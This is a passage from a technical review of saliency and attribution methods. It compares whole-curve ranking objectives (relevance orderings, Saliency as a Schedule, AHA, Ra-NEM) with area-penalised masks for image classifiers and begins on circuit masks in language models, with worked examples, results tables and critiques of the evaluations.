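| Any combination allowed | No limit |

The upper limit of 2.618 comes from Bernstein and colleagues. They assume that adding parts never lowers a set's value, that the value of two sets combined is at most the sum of their separate values, and that every set has a member whose removal lowers the value by no more than an equal share of the set's value. The cat's face violates the last assumption, because an equal share is 0.45 but removing either half lowers the value by 0.8.

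Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) proved the limits of 1.25 and 1.373 for diminishing returns in *Incremental Submodular Maximization*. The greedy method, which adds the most useful part at each step, guarantees only 1.582. Their method builds a better ordering in phases. Each phase picks the target size with the largest gain per part, then adds the members of the best set of that size, most useful first. This requires knowing the best set of every size in advance, so the result mainly proves that a good ordering exists.

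Even with diminishing returns, nested masks may not be the best at every size. Suppose piece A holds four clues, and B and C hold three each. A shares two of its clues with B and the other two with C, while B and C share none. The best single piece is A, with four clues, and the best pair is B and C, with six. Starting with A gives at most five clues at k = 2, and starting with B or C gives only three at k = 1.

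These limits don't carry over to image classifiers, whose outputs can fall when a mask adds pixels and whose features often work in combination. They do suggest that a ranking will do badly if the evidence comes in groups that are useless when incomplete, since a separate search at each size may then find much better masks. If the parts of the image contribute more or less independently, requiring the masks to be nested makes them only slightly worse.

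### When one ranking is best at every size

A single ranking can be optimal at every budget if the best sets are nested, so that the best set of k + 1 parts contains the best set of k. Møller and colleagues prove that maximising the area then finds all the best sets. A ranking can start with the best single part and, at each step, add the one part needed to form the best set one size larger. This ranking reaches the highest possible output at every budget, so its average is the highest possible, and any ranking that falls short at some budget has a lower average.

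The same argument works for any p(k) that gives every budget some probability. The weights affect the best ranking only when the best sets are not nested, meaning that a larger best set leaves out parts of a smaller one, as happens with the cat.

Nesting holds if the output is a sum of separate contributions. If the contributions are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best set of any size consists of the largest ones, so sorting them gives the ranking. Many attribution methods assume that such a sum approximates the model's output. If that were accurate for the masks in question, a whole-curve objective would involve no trade-off between mask sizes.

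In general, the best feature sets of different sizes need not be nested. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, rank subsets of features by the lowest error any classifier could achieve with them, and prove that any ranking is possible as long as adding features never increases the error. The best pair can therefore exclude the best single feature, and finding the best set of size k may require checking every set of that size. Their result concerns features for a whole classification problem, not a mask for one input, but it rules out any general argument that good sets must be nested.

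### The weights are a preference about size

The researcher still expresses a preference about size without λ, by choosing p(k). Putting all the weight on a single k gives the fixed-size problem again, and leaves the order of the pixels within the top k, and of those outside it, arbitrary. Equal weights favour large masks, in the sense that budgets of up to 1% of a 50,176-pixel image get only 1% of the weight. If p(k) is proportional to 1/k instead, those budgets get about 60%.

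Setting a benchmark's horizontal axis involves the same choice. The main score of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora and colleagues use for language models, is an area computed from ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, on a linear axis. Half of that axis lies between 50% and 100%, and a random ordering scores about 0.25 merely because the output recovers over that range. Arora and colleagues therefore add a Compactness score with a logarithmic axis, which is unrelated to the Compactness score that Brocki and colleagues use for images. Sizes from 0.1% to 1% make up less than 1% of the linear axis but a third of the logarithmic one.

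They still train with equal weights on all budgets. At the start of training, every component has the same score, so a budget of k gives each one the mask value k/n. Drawing a random k therefore picks a random point on the line between the two prompts' values. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores match a version of Integrated Gradients, with the mean subtracted and each part of the path weighted by p(k). At this first step, favoring small masks puts more weight on the part of the path where most of the input is still replaced.

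One advantage of p(k) over λ is that it doesn't depend on the units of the output. If we multiply every output by ten, the best ranking stays the same, whereas a penalised search with a fixed λ tends to return a larger mask. Changing from probabilities to an unbounded score can still change the best ranking, because a very high value at one size may then make up for low values at several others. Arora and colleagues cite this as another flaw in the benchmark's main score.

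### Relevance orderings

The earliest clear version of the objective appears in the work of Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*. They build on the rate-distortion framework of 2019, which looks for a small mask that keeps the classifier's score nearly constant when random values replace the other pixels. The number of pixels kept is the rate, and the distortion of a mask m is

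D(m) = average of (f(x) − f(m·x + (1−m)·r))²

where f(x) is the classifier's score for the original picture and r is random noise, with a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training data.

The original method minimised D(m) + λ · Σ mᵢ. Macdonald and colleagues first replaced the penalty with a limit, Σ mᵢ ≤ k, which gives one mask for each size. They then observed that the usual test of such masks depends only on the order of the pixels, and proposed searching for the order directly. Their relevance ordering minimises the average of D over the top-k masks for all k from 1 to n − 1. This is the whole-curve objective with equal weights, except that it minimises distortion instead of maximising an output.

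The difficulty is that an ordering is discrete, so gradient descent can't adjust it gradually. Macdonald and colleagues represent it as a table with a row for each part and a column for each position, where a 1 marks the position of each part. They then allow fractions, as long as every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a table is called a doubly stochastic matrix, and it is always a weighted average of ordinary orderings. Here is an equal mixture of the cat's two rankings:

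| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tail) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B (half face) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C (half face) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D (wall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sum of the first k columns is a mask of area k. For k = 1 the mask is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), for k = 2 it is (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and for k = 3 it is (1, 1, 1, 0). No value falls as k grows, so these soft masks are nested too.

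To improve the table, they use a stochastic version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw 40 budgets at random.
2. Calculate how the distortion at those budgets would change with each entry of the table.
3. Find the ordinary ordering that would lower the distortion most if these rates of change stayed constant.
4. Move the table part of the way towards that ordering, by a fraction that shrinks as the search goes on.

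Each step averages two valid tables, so the result is also valid and needs no correction. Because the distortion isn't convex, the search may stop at a table that isn't the best. Drawing only 40 budgets at random did no harm, and for masks of 20 to 80% of the pixels it did better than using all 783 budgets at every step.

### One ordering against separate masks

Macdonald and colleagues compared the ordering with separate masks on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, using a classifier with 99% accuracy. They kept more and more pixels in each method's order, replaced the rest with noise, and recorded distortion and accuracy.

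A mask optimised for one size had low distortion at that size and higher distortion than necessary at other sizes. Averaging the masks for several sizes gave a curve close to the lowest of the separate curves at each point, and performed better overall than any single mask. The relevance ordering performed best overall, but it was the only method trained on exactly the quantity the test measures, so its lead is weaker evidence than a lead on a different test would be.

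The digits may also have been an easy case for a ranking. In the digit examples, larger masks mostly kept the pixels of the smaller ones and added more, so the best sets were probably close to nested. In Gu and colleagues' experiment with photographs, masks of different sizes had much less in common.

Averaging the separate masks isn't equivalent to optimising the order. For the cat, the best sets of sizes one to four are {A}, {B, C}, {A, B, C} and all four pieces. A, B and C each appear in three of them, so averaging gives them equal scores. If the tie breaks as B, A, C, the average output is 0.6625, well below both rankings in the table. Averaging worked much better on MNIST, as expected when the best sets hardly conflict.

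The average has the advantage of working for larger images. Macdonald and colleagues also used STL-10, a set of colour photographs, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. With a separate value for each colour channel, n is 150,528, so the table for a full ordering would have almost 23 billion entries. Step 3 uses the Hungarian method to find the best ordinary ordering, and its running time grows with the cube of n. Each of these STL-10 images has 192 times as many parts as an MNIST image, so each search would take roughly seven million times as long. They therefore reported no relevance ordering for these photographs. The Hungarian method is still the standard choice for this step in their software, according to Besançon, Designolle and colleagues (2025) in *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library*.

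On STL-10 they averaged masks of 15 sizes instead. The average beat the penalised masks at every size. But the largest of the 15 masks kept only a third of the values, so the average contained little information about how to rank the remaining two thirds. When between 30% and 70% of the photograph was kept, keeping more sometimes made the result worse.

### Other ways to search for an order

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, explain a sentiment classifier for film reviews by ranking the words. They search for the ranking that maximises comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every budget k, where k is the number of top-ranked words selected. The search uses neither gradients nor matrices. An average sentence has 19 words, which can be in about 120 quadrillion orders, but the search can score an unfinished ranking because the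 score is a sum with one term for each budget, and the term for budget k depends only on the top k words.

Their beam search extends many partial rankings by one word at a time and keeps the 100 with the highest scores so far. Keeping several rankings matters when words work in combination. With double weight on k = 2, a search that keeps only one ranking of the cat's pieces starts with the tail and ends with a score of 3.6. A search that keeps two rankings also retains one that starts with half the face. It adds the other half at the next step and reaches 3.9.

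On the reviews, beam search scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random order. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near the input, and SHAP divides the prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory. Beam search looks directly for the highest score, so it should beat methods that don't. The more useful findings are the size of its lead and that keeping more than about ten partial rankings added little.

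*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also averaged sufficiency over several sizes, but described each explanation as a set of features instead of a ranking.

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, build nested masks for images at several fixed areas. They optimise the smallest mask first, and each larger mask can only add to the one before it. They average the masks to get the ranking. The smallest area has priority because optimising the larger masks cannot change the smallest one. For the cat, starting with one piece would put the tail first, however much weight the pair had.

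Møller and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no earlier method that optimised the insertion or deletion curve directly, but the relevance orderings of 2021 and the beam search of 2022 both did so. The newer methods mostly reduce the computation needed for training. Schinagl and colleagues keep the doubly stochastic matrix but replace the Hungarian method with repeated rescaling of the matrix's rows and columns. Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores and take the top k. Arora and colleagues learn a single score for each component, so they need no matrix.

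## Do whole-curve objectives find better masks for image classifiers?

The cleanest test of a whole-curve objective would change only the loss. The same mask-producing network would be trained twice for the same classifier, once with a size penalty and once on the whole curve, and the masks compared on the same photographs. Comparing Ra-NEM, the method of Møller and colleagues, with the older method NEMt comes close to this, because the two use identical mask networks but NEMt has a setting for mask size. Two other whole-curve methods, Saliency as a Schedule and AHA, have no such counterpart, so their results are better evidence about how to train a ranking than about whether a ranking beats an area penalty.

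### Twenty masks from one map

In *Saliency as a Schedule* (2024), Singh and Namboodiri object that an area penalty needs tuning against the main loss, and that a fixed area needs tuning to the dataset. They give every pixel of a photograph a score and turn the scores into 20 masks of increasing size. The value of pixel i in mask number k is

mᵢ = σ(sᵢ − t_k)

where sᵢ is the pixel's score, t_k is the cutoff for that mask, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If four pixels have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a cutoff of 1 gives the mask (0.73, 0.50, 0.27, 0.12). Lowering the cutoff to 0 gives (0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27). Every value rises as the cutoff falls, so the soft masks are nested.

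Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Smooth the scores, then sharpen the transitions between high and low ones.
2. Find the 20 cutoffs that make the masks grow in equal steps.
3. Run the classifier on the 20 masked photographs and add up the label's scores.
4. Change the pixels' scores by gradient descent to raise this sum.

The loss has no area term. In its deletion form, the search inverts the masks and lowers the sum instead of raising it. Singh and Namboodiri combined both forms in their main tests. The masks' smoothness still comes from outside the classifier, as it does for extremal masks.

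They measure a mask's size by the sum of its squared values, which understates the size of grey masks. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the same size as one that keeps a quarter of the pixels and removes the rest. The search can therefore show the classifier a half-blurred version of the whole photograph at a size that should mean only 25% of the pixels are kept. The template penalty of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi would push those grey values towards 0 or 1.

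In Singh and Namboodiri's example, the curve of the label's score against mask size developed a hump as the search went on. The small masks revealed the useful regions first, so the larger ones could add only irrelevant regions, which lowered the score until the mask reached the full photograph.

Saliency as a Schedule tested its method on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny colour photographs, with two networks for each dataset. It reported insertion, deletion and the difference between them, and its method came first in 15 of the 18 measurements. Because the difference is calculated from the other two scores, only 12 of the measurements are separate, and the method won 10 of those. All of its losses were on MNIST. With the VGG16 network, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.526 on CIFAR-100, against 0.391 for the best rival, but only 0.549 against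 0.542 on MNIST.

The test is somewhat independent of the search, because it uses strictly binary masks and fills in removed pixels with a noisy estimate from their surroundings, whereas the search uses soft masks and blur. But the test compared the method only with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and two simpler gradient methods, none of which searches for a mask. Singh and Namboodiri compared their maps with penalised and fixed-area masks only by eye, on ImageNet photographs, so their scores don't show whether dropping the area term helped.

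### Sorting with fractions

Saliency as a Schedule needs a new search for every photograph. With 20 masks, two forms of the loss and 200 steps, the search for one CIFAR image requires 8,000 masked copies. AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), the method of Schinagl and colleagues, moves most of this work to a training stage. It trains a network on ImageNet's training photographs to produce a map directly, which takes 0.016 seconds for a new photograph. The network uses features from DINOv3, a large pretrained image model whose weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the layers that turn these features into a map for a given label.

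To sort the parts in a way that gradient descent can adjust, AHA uses the same kind of table as the relevance orderings of 2021, with a row for each part and a column for each position, but fills it without the slow Hungarian method. For K parts, the target positions have evenly spaced values from 1 down to 1/K. The entry for part i and position j starts as

−(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

where aᵢ is the part's score and pⱼ is the value of the position. Training then takes these steps:

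1. Add random noise from the Gumbel distribution to every entry, so that the network tries different orders.
2. Divide by a temperature τ and take exponentials, which makes every entry positive.
3. Divide each row by its sum and each column by its sum, and repeat this 30 times.
4. Add up the columns for the first k positions to get the mask of size k.

The repeated rescaling is the Sinkhorn method, and the version with noise is called Gumbel-Sinkhorn.

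Two parts are enough to show how it behaves. Their positions have the values 1 and 0.5. Without noise, the rescaling gives the first part a share of the top position equal to

σ((a₁ − a₂) / 2τ)

With τ = 1, a gap of 0.1 between the scores gives the higher-scoring part 0.51 of the top position, so the one-part mask is an almost even blend of both parts. A gap of 1 gives 0.62, and a gap of 6 gives 0.95, which is close to selecting that part alone. Schinagl and colleagues argue that training favours large gaps, because a blended mask changes the whole photograph weakly and flattens both curves.

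A table for all 50,176 pixels of a photograph would have about 2.5 billion entries. AHA instead averages the scores within the squares of a grid and sorts the squares. The grid has 7 to 28 squares per side, so the largest table has about 615,000 entries. The grid's size and position change at random during training. The finished map still has a separate value for every pixel.

Coarse squares also make it harder for the network to exploit quirks in how the classifier responds to single pixels, the problem that caused the swirls and sharp marks in Fong and Vedaldi's masks. Varying the grid helped a little. On photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.715 with random grids, 0.710 with a fixed 28 by 28 grid, and 0.671 with a fixed 7 by 7 grid.

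The loss is the deletion area minus the insertion area, both estimated from 16 mask sizes, plus a small penalty on isolated peaks. For a difficult photograph, a user can continue training for a few steps on that photograph alone, which Schinagl and colleagues call refinement.

### What AHA gains and where

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and averaged the scores over three replacement values (black, average colour and blur). For each classifier, the table compares AHA with the rival method that had the largest difference between insertion and deletion. The two ViT classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a photograph into square patches, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network. TIS scores patches by running the transformer on subsets of them.

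| Classifier | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 0.496 |
| | AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.473 |
| | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.121 | 0.527 |
| ViT-B/32 | TIS | 0.609 | 0.170 | 0.439 |
| | AHA | 0.565 | 0.147 | 0.418 |
| | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.608 | 0.126 | 0.482 |
| ConvNeXt | Grad-CAM | 0.627 | 0.275 | 0.352 |
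| | AHA | 0.591 | 0.174 | 0.417 |
| | AHA, three refinement steps | 0.608 | 0.158 | 0.450 |

With refinement, AHA has the best difference for all three classifiers, but its insertion score is clearly the best only for ViT-B/16. On insertion, it ties with TIS for ViT-B/32 and is behind Grad-CAM, a much simpler method, for ConvNeXt. Most of AHA's advantage comes from deletion, so it is better at finding pixels the classifier needs than at finding a small set of pixels that is enough for the label.

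Metric-driven attributions (MDA) also optimises the insertion and deletion scores directly. Walker, Jha and Ewetz published it in 2025, so it is another earlier method that Møller and colleagues overlooked. For each photograph, MDA searches for the best order and strength for altering a vision transformer's patches, which takes 13.6 seconds on ViT-B/16. Schinagl and colleagues repeated MDA's evaluation on 5,000 photographs that the classifier labelled with high confidence, and added two tests that AHA doesn't train on. ROAD fills removed regions with a noisy estimate from their surroundings, and MAS accounts for the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. Higher scores are better throughout, and AHA ran without refinement.

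| Test | AHA | MDA | TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.716 | 0.624 | 0.565 |
| ROAD | 0.555 | 0.498 | 0.543 |
| MAS | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.230 |

AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on the measure AHA trains on but by only 0.012 on ROAD, and MDA beats AHA on MAS. AHA still does well on measures it wasn't built for, but part of its lead seems specific to the training measure.

A transfer experiment also suggests that a map can score well while containing little information about the particular classifier it is supposed to explain. Schinagl and colleagues used maps from the AHA network trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. The maps scored 0.650, which was worse than the 0.715 for the network trained for ViT-B/16 but better than the 0.624 that MDA reached by searching on ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, since related classifiers may not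 need separately trained networks. But if two classifiers both recognise a dog by the dog itself, a map that outlines the dog will score well for either one, and DINOv3 may be good at drawing that outline.

To test the method on a classifier with unusual behaviour, Schinagl and colleagues retrained ViT-B/16 with a white circle on every training photograph of sunglasses. Its accuracy on sunglasses photographs with the circle rose to 100%. They then applied an AHA network trained on the original classifier. Without refinement, its map marked the usual features of the class and missed the circle, because the network was predicting what had mattered to the original classifier. Over five refinement steps on the altered classifier, the map moved towards the circle. The evidence is a set of example images rather than a score, but the researchers knew what the classifier had learned.

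Refinement reduces this risk and takes about half a second per photograph on ViT-B/16. Training takes about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards, so AHA saves time over MDA only after roughly 1,200 photographs, and over TIS only after about 14,000. None of these comparisons included penalised or fixed-area masks, which are the most important methods to compare against here.

### From an area penalty to random budgets

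Ra-NEM belongs to a family of methods called neural explanation masks. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, NEM-U. It attaches a second network to a frozen one and combines features from several depths of the frozen network into a mask the same size as the photograph. Once trained, the second network produces a mask in one pass.

NEM-U explains a network's internal summary of a photograph instead of a label. Its loss has three parts:

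λ₁ · (gap between the summaries of the masked and full photographs) + λ₂ · (L1 norm of the mask) + a term meant to push values towards 0 or 1

Its designers chose λ₁ = 1.5 and λ₂ = 1 by eye, because these values gave sparse, coherent masks for validation photographs. This is an example of the sparsity prior, since a person's idea of a good mask determined how heavily the loss penalised area.

The second method, *NEMt*, by Møller, Amiri and colleagues (2025), was designed for medical images. It directs the mask to a particular label and adds smoothing to reduce artefacts. The Ra-NEM paper says that all earlier methods in the family need a setting that trades accuracy against complexity, and uses 1/50 for NEMt. Its experiment therefore compares a whole-curve objective with a size trade-off, but the paper doesn't give NEMt's loss, so the trade-off may or may not be a plain L1 penalty.

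Ra-NEM keeps the mask network and drops the trade-off. The network gives every pixel a score, training draws a random budget k, and the loss is minus the label's probability when only the top k pixels remain. The masking step works as follows:

1. Subtract the same constant from all the scores, so that their exponentials add up to 1. This keeps the numbers stable and doesn't affect their order.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each pixel and add −log(−log u) to its score. This is Gumbel noise.
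3. Sort the noisy scores from highest to lowest.
4. Subtract the first score that misses the cut from all of them, and apply the sigmoid.
5. Set the top k values to exactly 1 and the rest to 0, but keep the slopes of the sigmoid for calculating the gradient.
6. Return the values to their original positions and blend the photograph with the replacement value.

The table shows the steps for the four pieces of the dog photograph, with invented scores and a budget of 2. It omits the constant from step 1 because it cancels out in step 4.

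| | Face | Trunk | Legs | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.1 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Noisy score | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.6 |
| After subtracting 0.7 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.3 |
| Sigmoid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The noise has moved the legs ahead of the trunk, so the classifier sees the face and the legs. Taking the top k after adding Gumbel noise, known as the Gumbel top-k trick, is equivalent to drawing k pieces one at a time without replacement, where the chance of drawing a piece is proportional to the exponential of its score. With these scores, the first draw is the face 61% of the time, the trunk 22%, the legs 14% and the lawn 3%. Training therefore samples many orders at first and fewer as the gaps between the scores grow. The trick needs one sort for any k, whereas L2X, the method that encoded digits in single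 pixels, repeats its sampling k times.

A hard cut, like a count of pixels, has no useful slope, so step 5 uses a straight-through gradient. The classifier receives a mask of zeros and ones, but the training step adjusts the scores as if the mask had contained the sigmoid values. For a given effect on the output, pixels near the cut receive the largest corrections, because the sigmoid's slope falls from 0.25 at the cut to 0.007 at a distance of 5. This gradient is an approximation and may not point towards a better ranking. The advantage of the straight-through method over the soft masks of AHA and Saliency as a Schedule is that training and testing use the same kind of mask.

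### How many budgets are enough

For each photograph, Ra-NEM uses six budgets per step instead of all 50,176. With independent draws and an output between 0 and 1, the bound from Møller and colleagues keeps the error within 0.1 in 95% of cases for 185 budgets, but only within about 0.55 for six. A single estimate is therefore too unreliable to use alone, and training has to rely on averaging over many steps. The guarantee is stronger when the curve is flatter or the sample covers a larger share of all the budgets.

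The paper's checklist describes a better sampling method than the one in the proof. The method divides the range of budgets into six equal bins and draws one budget from each. If the insertion curve never falls, the error can't exceed a sixth of the curve's total rise, because the curve's value at each sampled budget and its average over that bin both lie between its values at the bin's two ends.

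Ra-NEM's loss covers only the tests in which the top pixels remain. Møller and colleagues' statement that insertion and deletion are equivalent when they use the same replacement value holds for the formula they print, which removes the least important pixels first. The usual deletion test removes the most important pixels first, so it shows the classifier the dog without its face, a mask that Ra-NEM's loss would rarely produce once the face ranks first. Ra-NEM therefore trains for sufficiency at every size but has no term for necessity, whereas AHA trains for both.

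### The same network with a different loss

Møller and colleagues trained the NEMt and Ra-NEM networks for four classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 1,000 others. The two networks had the same design and number of trainable weights. The scores below are insertion minus deletion, with blur as the replacement for insertion and black for deletion. The fixed-area masks come from the 2019 method of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, with the area set to 10%.

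| Classifier | Ra-NEM | NEMt | Fixed area | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.505 | 0.436 | 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.251 | 0.253 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.384 | 0.336 |

Ra-NEM beats NEMt on every classifier, by 0.071 on average. The smallest lead is 0.028, on ConvNeXt, though the paper's discussion mistakenly gives it as 0.095. The differences are statistically significant except on VGG16, where the scores presumably varied too much between photographs.

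Some of the lead comes from extra computation. Ra-NEM tries six masks per photograph at each step and takes about twice as long to train as NEMt. For ResNet50, Møller and colleagues also trained it with other numbers of budgets:

| Method | Budgets per step | Training time (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMt | – | 335 | 0.505 |
| Ra-NEM | 1 | 252 | 0.520 |
| Ra-NEM | 2 | 310 | 0.560 |
| Ra-NEM | 4 | 463 | 0.596 |
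| Ra-NEM | 6 | 700 | 0.607 |
| Ra-NEM | 8 | 967 | 0.617 |

With two budgets, Ra-NEM trains in slightly less time than NEMt and still leads by 0.055, a little over half its full lead. With one budget, it leads by only 0.015, which is less than the variation between training runs. Five repetitions with six budgets scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the main reported score of 0.607. Using their average of 0.591 would reduce the lead over NEMt from 0.102 to 0.086. Møller and colleagues don't report repeated runs for NEMt or for the other classifiers, so the small lead on ConvNeXt could be partly luck.

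### Judging a set by its order

The test also favours methods that rank pixels over methods that select a set of them. NEMt and the fixed-area method both look for a set of important pixels, and their masks consist largely of values near 0 and 1. Like SSplain's masks, they give little information about the order of the pixels, which an insertion curve tests. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of method solve different problems and that comparing them may introduce bias.

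An invented example shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose two methods find the same 10% of a photograph. Restoring those pixels raises the label's probability from 0.05 to 0.90, and removing them lowers it from 0.90 to 0.05. The first method gives the pixels no particular order, so both curves change steadily until they reach 10%. The second puts the most useful pixels first, so its curves finish changing at 5%. The second method's insertion area is about 0.02 higher and its deletion area about 0.02 lower, so it scores about 0.04 higher even though both methods found the same pixels. Ra-NEM's lead on ConvNeXt is smaller than 0.04, and its lead on ViT isn't much larger.

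A better order is an improvement for a reader who wants a ranking, but it isn't evidence that the whole-curve objective finds smaller masks than a size penalty does. One could test this by measuring the area of each NEMt mask, giving Ra-NEM the same number of pixels, and comparing the label's probability on the two masked photographs. This would evaluate both methods at the size of NEMt's mask, and the order of the pixels inside the mask would have no effect.

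The replacement value makes a large difference too. Møller and colleagues repeated the ConvNeXt test with a single replacement value for both curves. Ra-NEM led RISE by 0.466 to 0.267 with black, but by only 0.261 to 0.198 with blur, which cut its lead by two thirds. The order of the three methods stayed the same each time. Changing the replacement value during training had much less effect. Networks trained with just one of blur, noise or black scored between 0.450 and 0.465, compared with 0.468 for all three together.

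### Where one pass goes wrong

On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth of nine methods. The fixed-area masks beat it by 0.079 and RISE beat it by 0.137, so a better objective didn't guarantee better masks. Both of those methods test masks on the photograph they are explaining, whereas Ra-NEM predicts the map from what it learned on other photographs. Møller and colleagues think this is the main reason for its weaker results. In the photographs on which it did worst compared with other methods, they found that it had sometimes swapped foreground and background on VGG16, and had marked the wrong object on ResNet50.

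AHA's results support this explanation, because a few refinement steps on the photograph itself raised every score. Nobody has reported the same experiment for Ra-NEM. Møller and colleagues also suggest that smooth masks suit convolutional networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50, and may suit ViT and ConvNeXt less well. RISE and the fixed-area method, which both favour smooth regions, lose much of their advantage on ViT and ConvNeXt. A preference for smooth regions, like a preference for small ones, may therefore help or hurt depending on the classifier.

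Searching for a mask on each photograph is slower than predicting one with a network. On ResNet50, RISE took 9.2 seconds per photograph and the fixed-area method took 3.3, while Ra-NEM took 0.003. NEMt took 0.006, so Ra-NEM's speed comes from predicting masks with a network and has little to do with the whole-curve objective.

Because Ra-NEM predicts its maps, it could learn to outline objects regardless of how the classifier uses them. To test this, Møller and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones and measured the correlation between the old and new maps. A method that ignores the classifier would produce the same map, giving a correlation of 1. The average correlation was 0.05 for Ra-NEM and 0.19 for NEMt. This result is reassuring but fairly weak, because the mask network receives the photograph only as the classifier's features. Randomizing the weights scrambles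 those features, which would spoil the map even if the network had learned only to outline objects.

The maps also changed little when Møller and colleagues added slight noise to the photographs. Ra-NEM's maps were more stable than NEMt's on three of the four classifiers, while NEMt's were more stable on ResNet50. A stable map is less likely to be an accident of the photograph's exact pixel values, though it isn't necessarily faithful.

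One result in the paper comes close to measuring mask size. Møller and colleagues blacked out pixels in the order each method ranked them and recorded how much of the photograph they had to black out before the classifier changed its label. On ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the photograph with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24.2% with RISE's and 31.3% with Integrated Gradients'. On ConvNeXt, the figures were 21.2%, 43.8% and 53.2%. Ra-NEM's masks are clearly the most compact of the three by this necessity test, even though its loss has no term for necessity.

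That comparison leaves out NEMt and the fixed-area masks, the two methods whose objectives include mask size. The captions of the paper's results tables for each classifier mention complexity and sparsity, but the tables have no columns for them. We therefore don't know how much of a photograph Ra-NEM needs to preserve a label's probability, or whether NEMt needs more.

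## Do they find smaller sets of components inside language models?

Language models offer a better test of mask size than the comparison of Ra-NEM with NEMt. Arora and colleagues used the same models and tasks to train penalised masks at many sizes and a single ranking for all sizes. They scored both at the same ten sizes.

### Removing a component

Given a prompt, a language model assigns every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. After "The friends", a good model gives "have" a higher logit than "has". The difference between the two logits measures how much more probable the model makes the right word than the wrong one.

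The mask covers parts of the model's computation instead of parts of the prompt. The coarsest masks cover attention heads, which carry information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word separately. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which makes 157 components when the input is included. Other masks cover the connections between components, called edges, or the individual neurons in the MLP blocks. A circuit is a set of parts that performs a task.

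To remove a component, they replace its value with the one it has on a contrasting prompt, here "The friend". This erases only what differs between the two prompts. A penalty therefore drops any component that has the same value on both, just as it drops the dog's black nose on a black background. Mask values between 0 and 1 blend the two values, as they do for pixels. Unlike pixels, components depend on each other, so a later component can change even with a mask value of 1 if the mask has altered an earlier one.

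Most of these masks also describe a task instead of a single input. Training uses hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs, and the finished mask shows which components the model needs for the task on average.

### Two penalised methods

Differentiable binary masking (DBM) gives every component a score s and a mask value of

m = σ(s / τ)

where the temperature τ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. A score of 2 gives a mask value of 0.51 at τ = 50, 0.88 at τ = 1 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.1. The mask therefore starts out nearly uniform and ends up nearly binary. In the version that Arora and colleagues tested, training maximises the logit difference minus λ times the average mask value, with λ = 6. Keeping one more component costs 6/157, or about 0.04 logits, in GPT-2 small. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,057 components, it costs about 0.006. The same coefficient is almost seven times weaker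 there.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced the other method, Edge Pruning, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). It creates each mask value in three steps:

1. Combine the edge's score with random noise and apply a sigmoid, which gives a number v between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch the number to 1.2v − 0.1.
3. Set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

Under the hard-concrete distribution, a v of 0.05 becomes exactly 0, 0.5 stays at 0.5, and 0.95 becomes exactly 1. The result is often exactly 0, which a plain sigmoid never reaches. The chance of a zero changes smoothly with the score, so gradient descent can adjust the expected number of edges kept.

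The researcher chooses a target sparsity t, which is the share of edges to remove. If q is the expected share removed so far, the loss includes

λ₁ · (t − q) + λ₂ · (t − q)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are Lagrange multipliers. Training changes the mask to lower the loss and changes the multipliers to raise it. With a target sparsity of 0.95 and a current sparsity of 0.80, the gap is 0.15, so λ₁ rises and pushes the mask harder toward sparsity. If the mask becomes too sparse, the gap turns negative and λ₁ falls. The researcher chooses the target size and training sets the multipliers, which avoids much of the trouble with choosing λ by hand, but each run still produces a mask for only one size.

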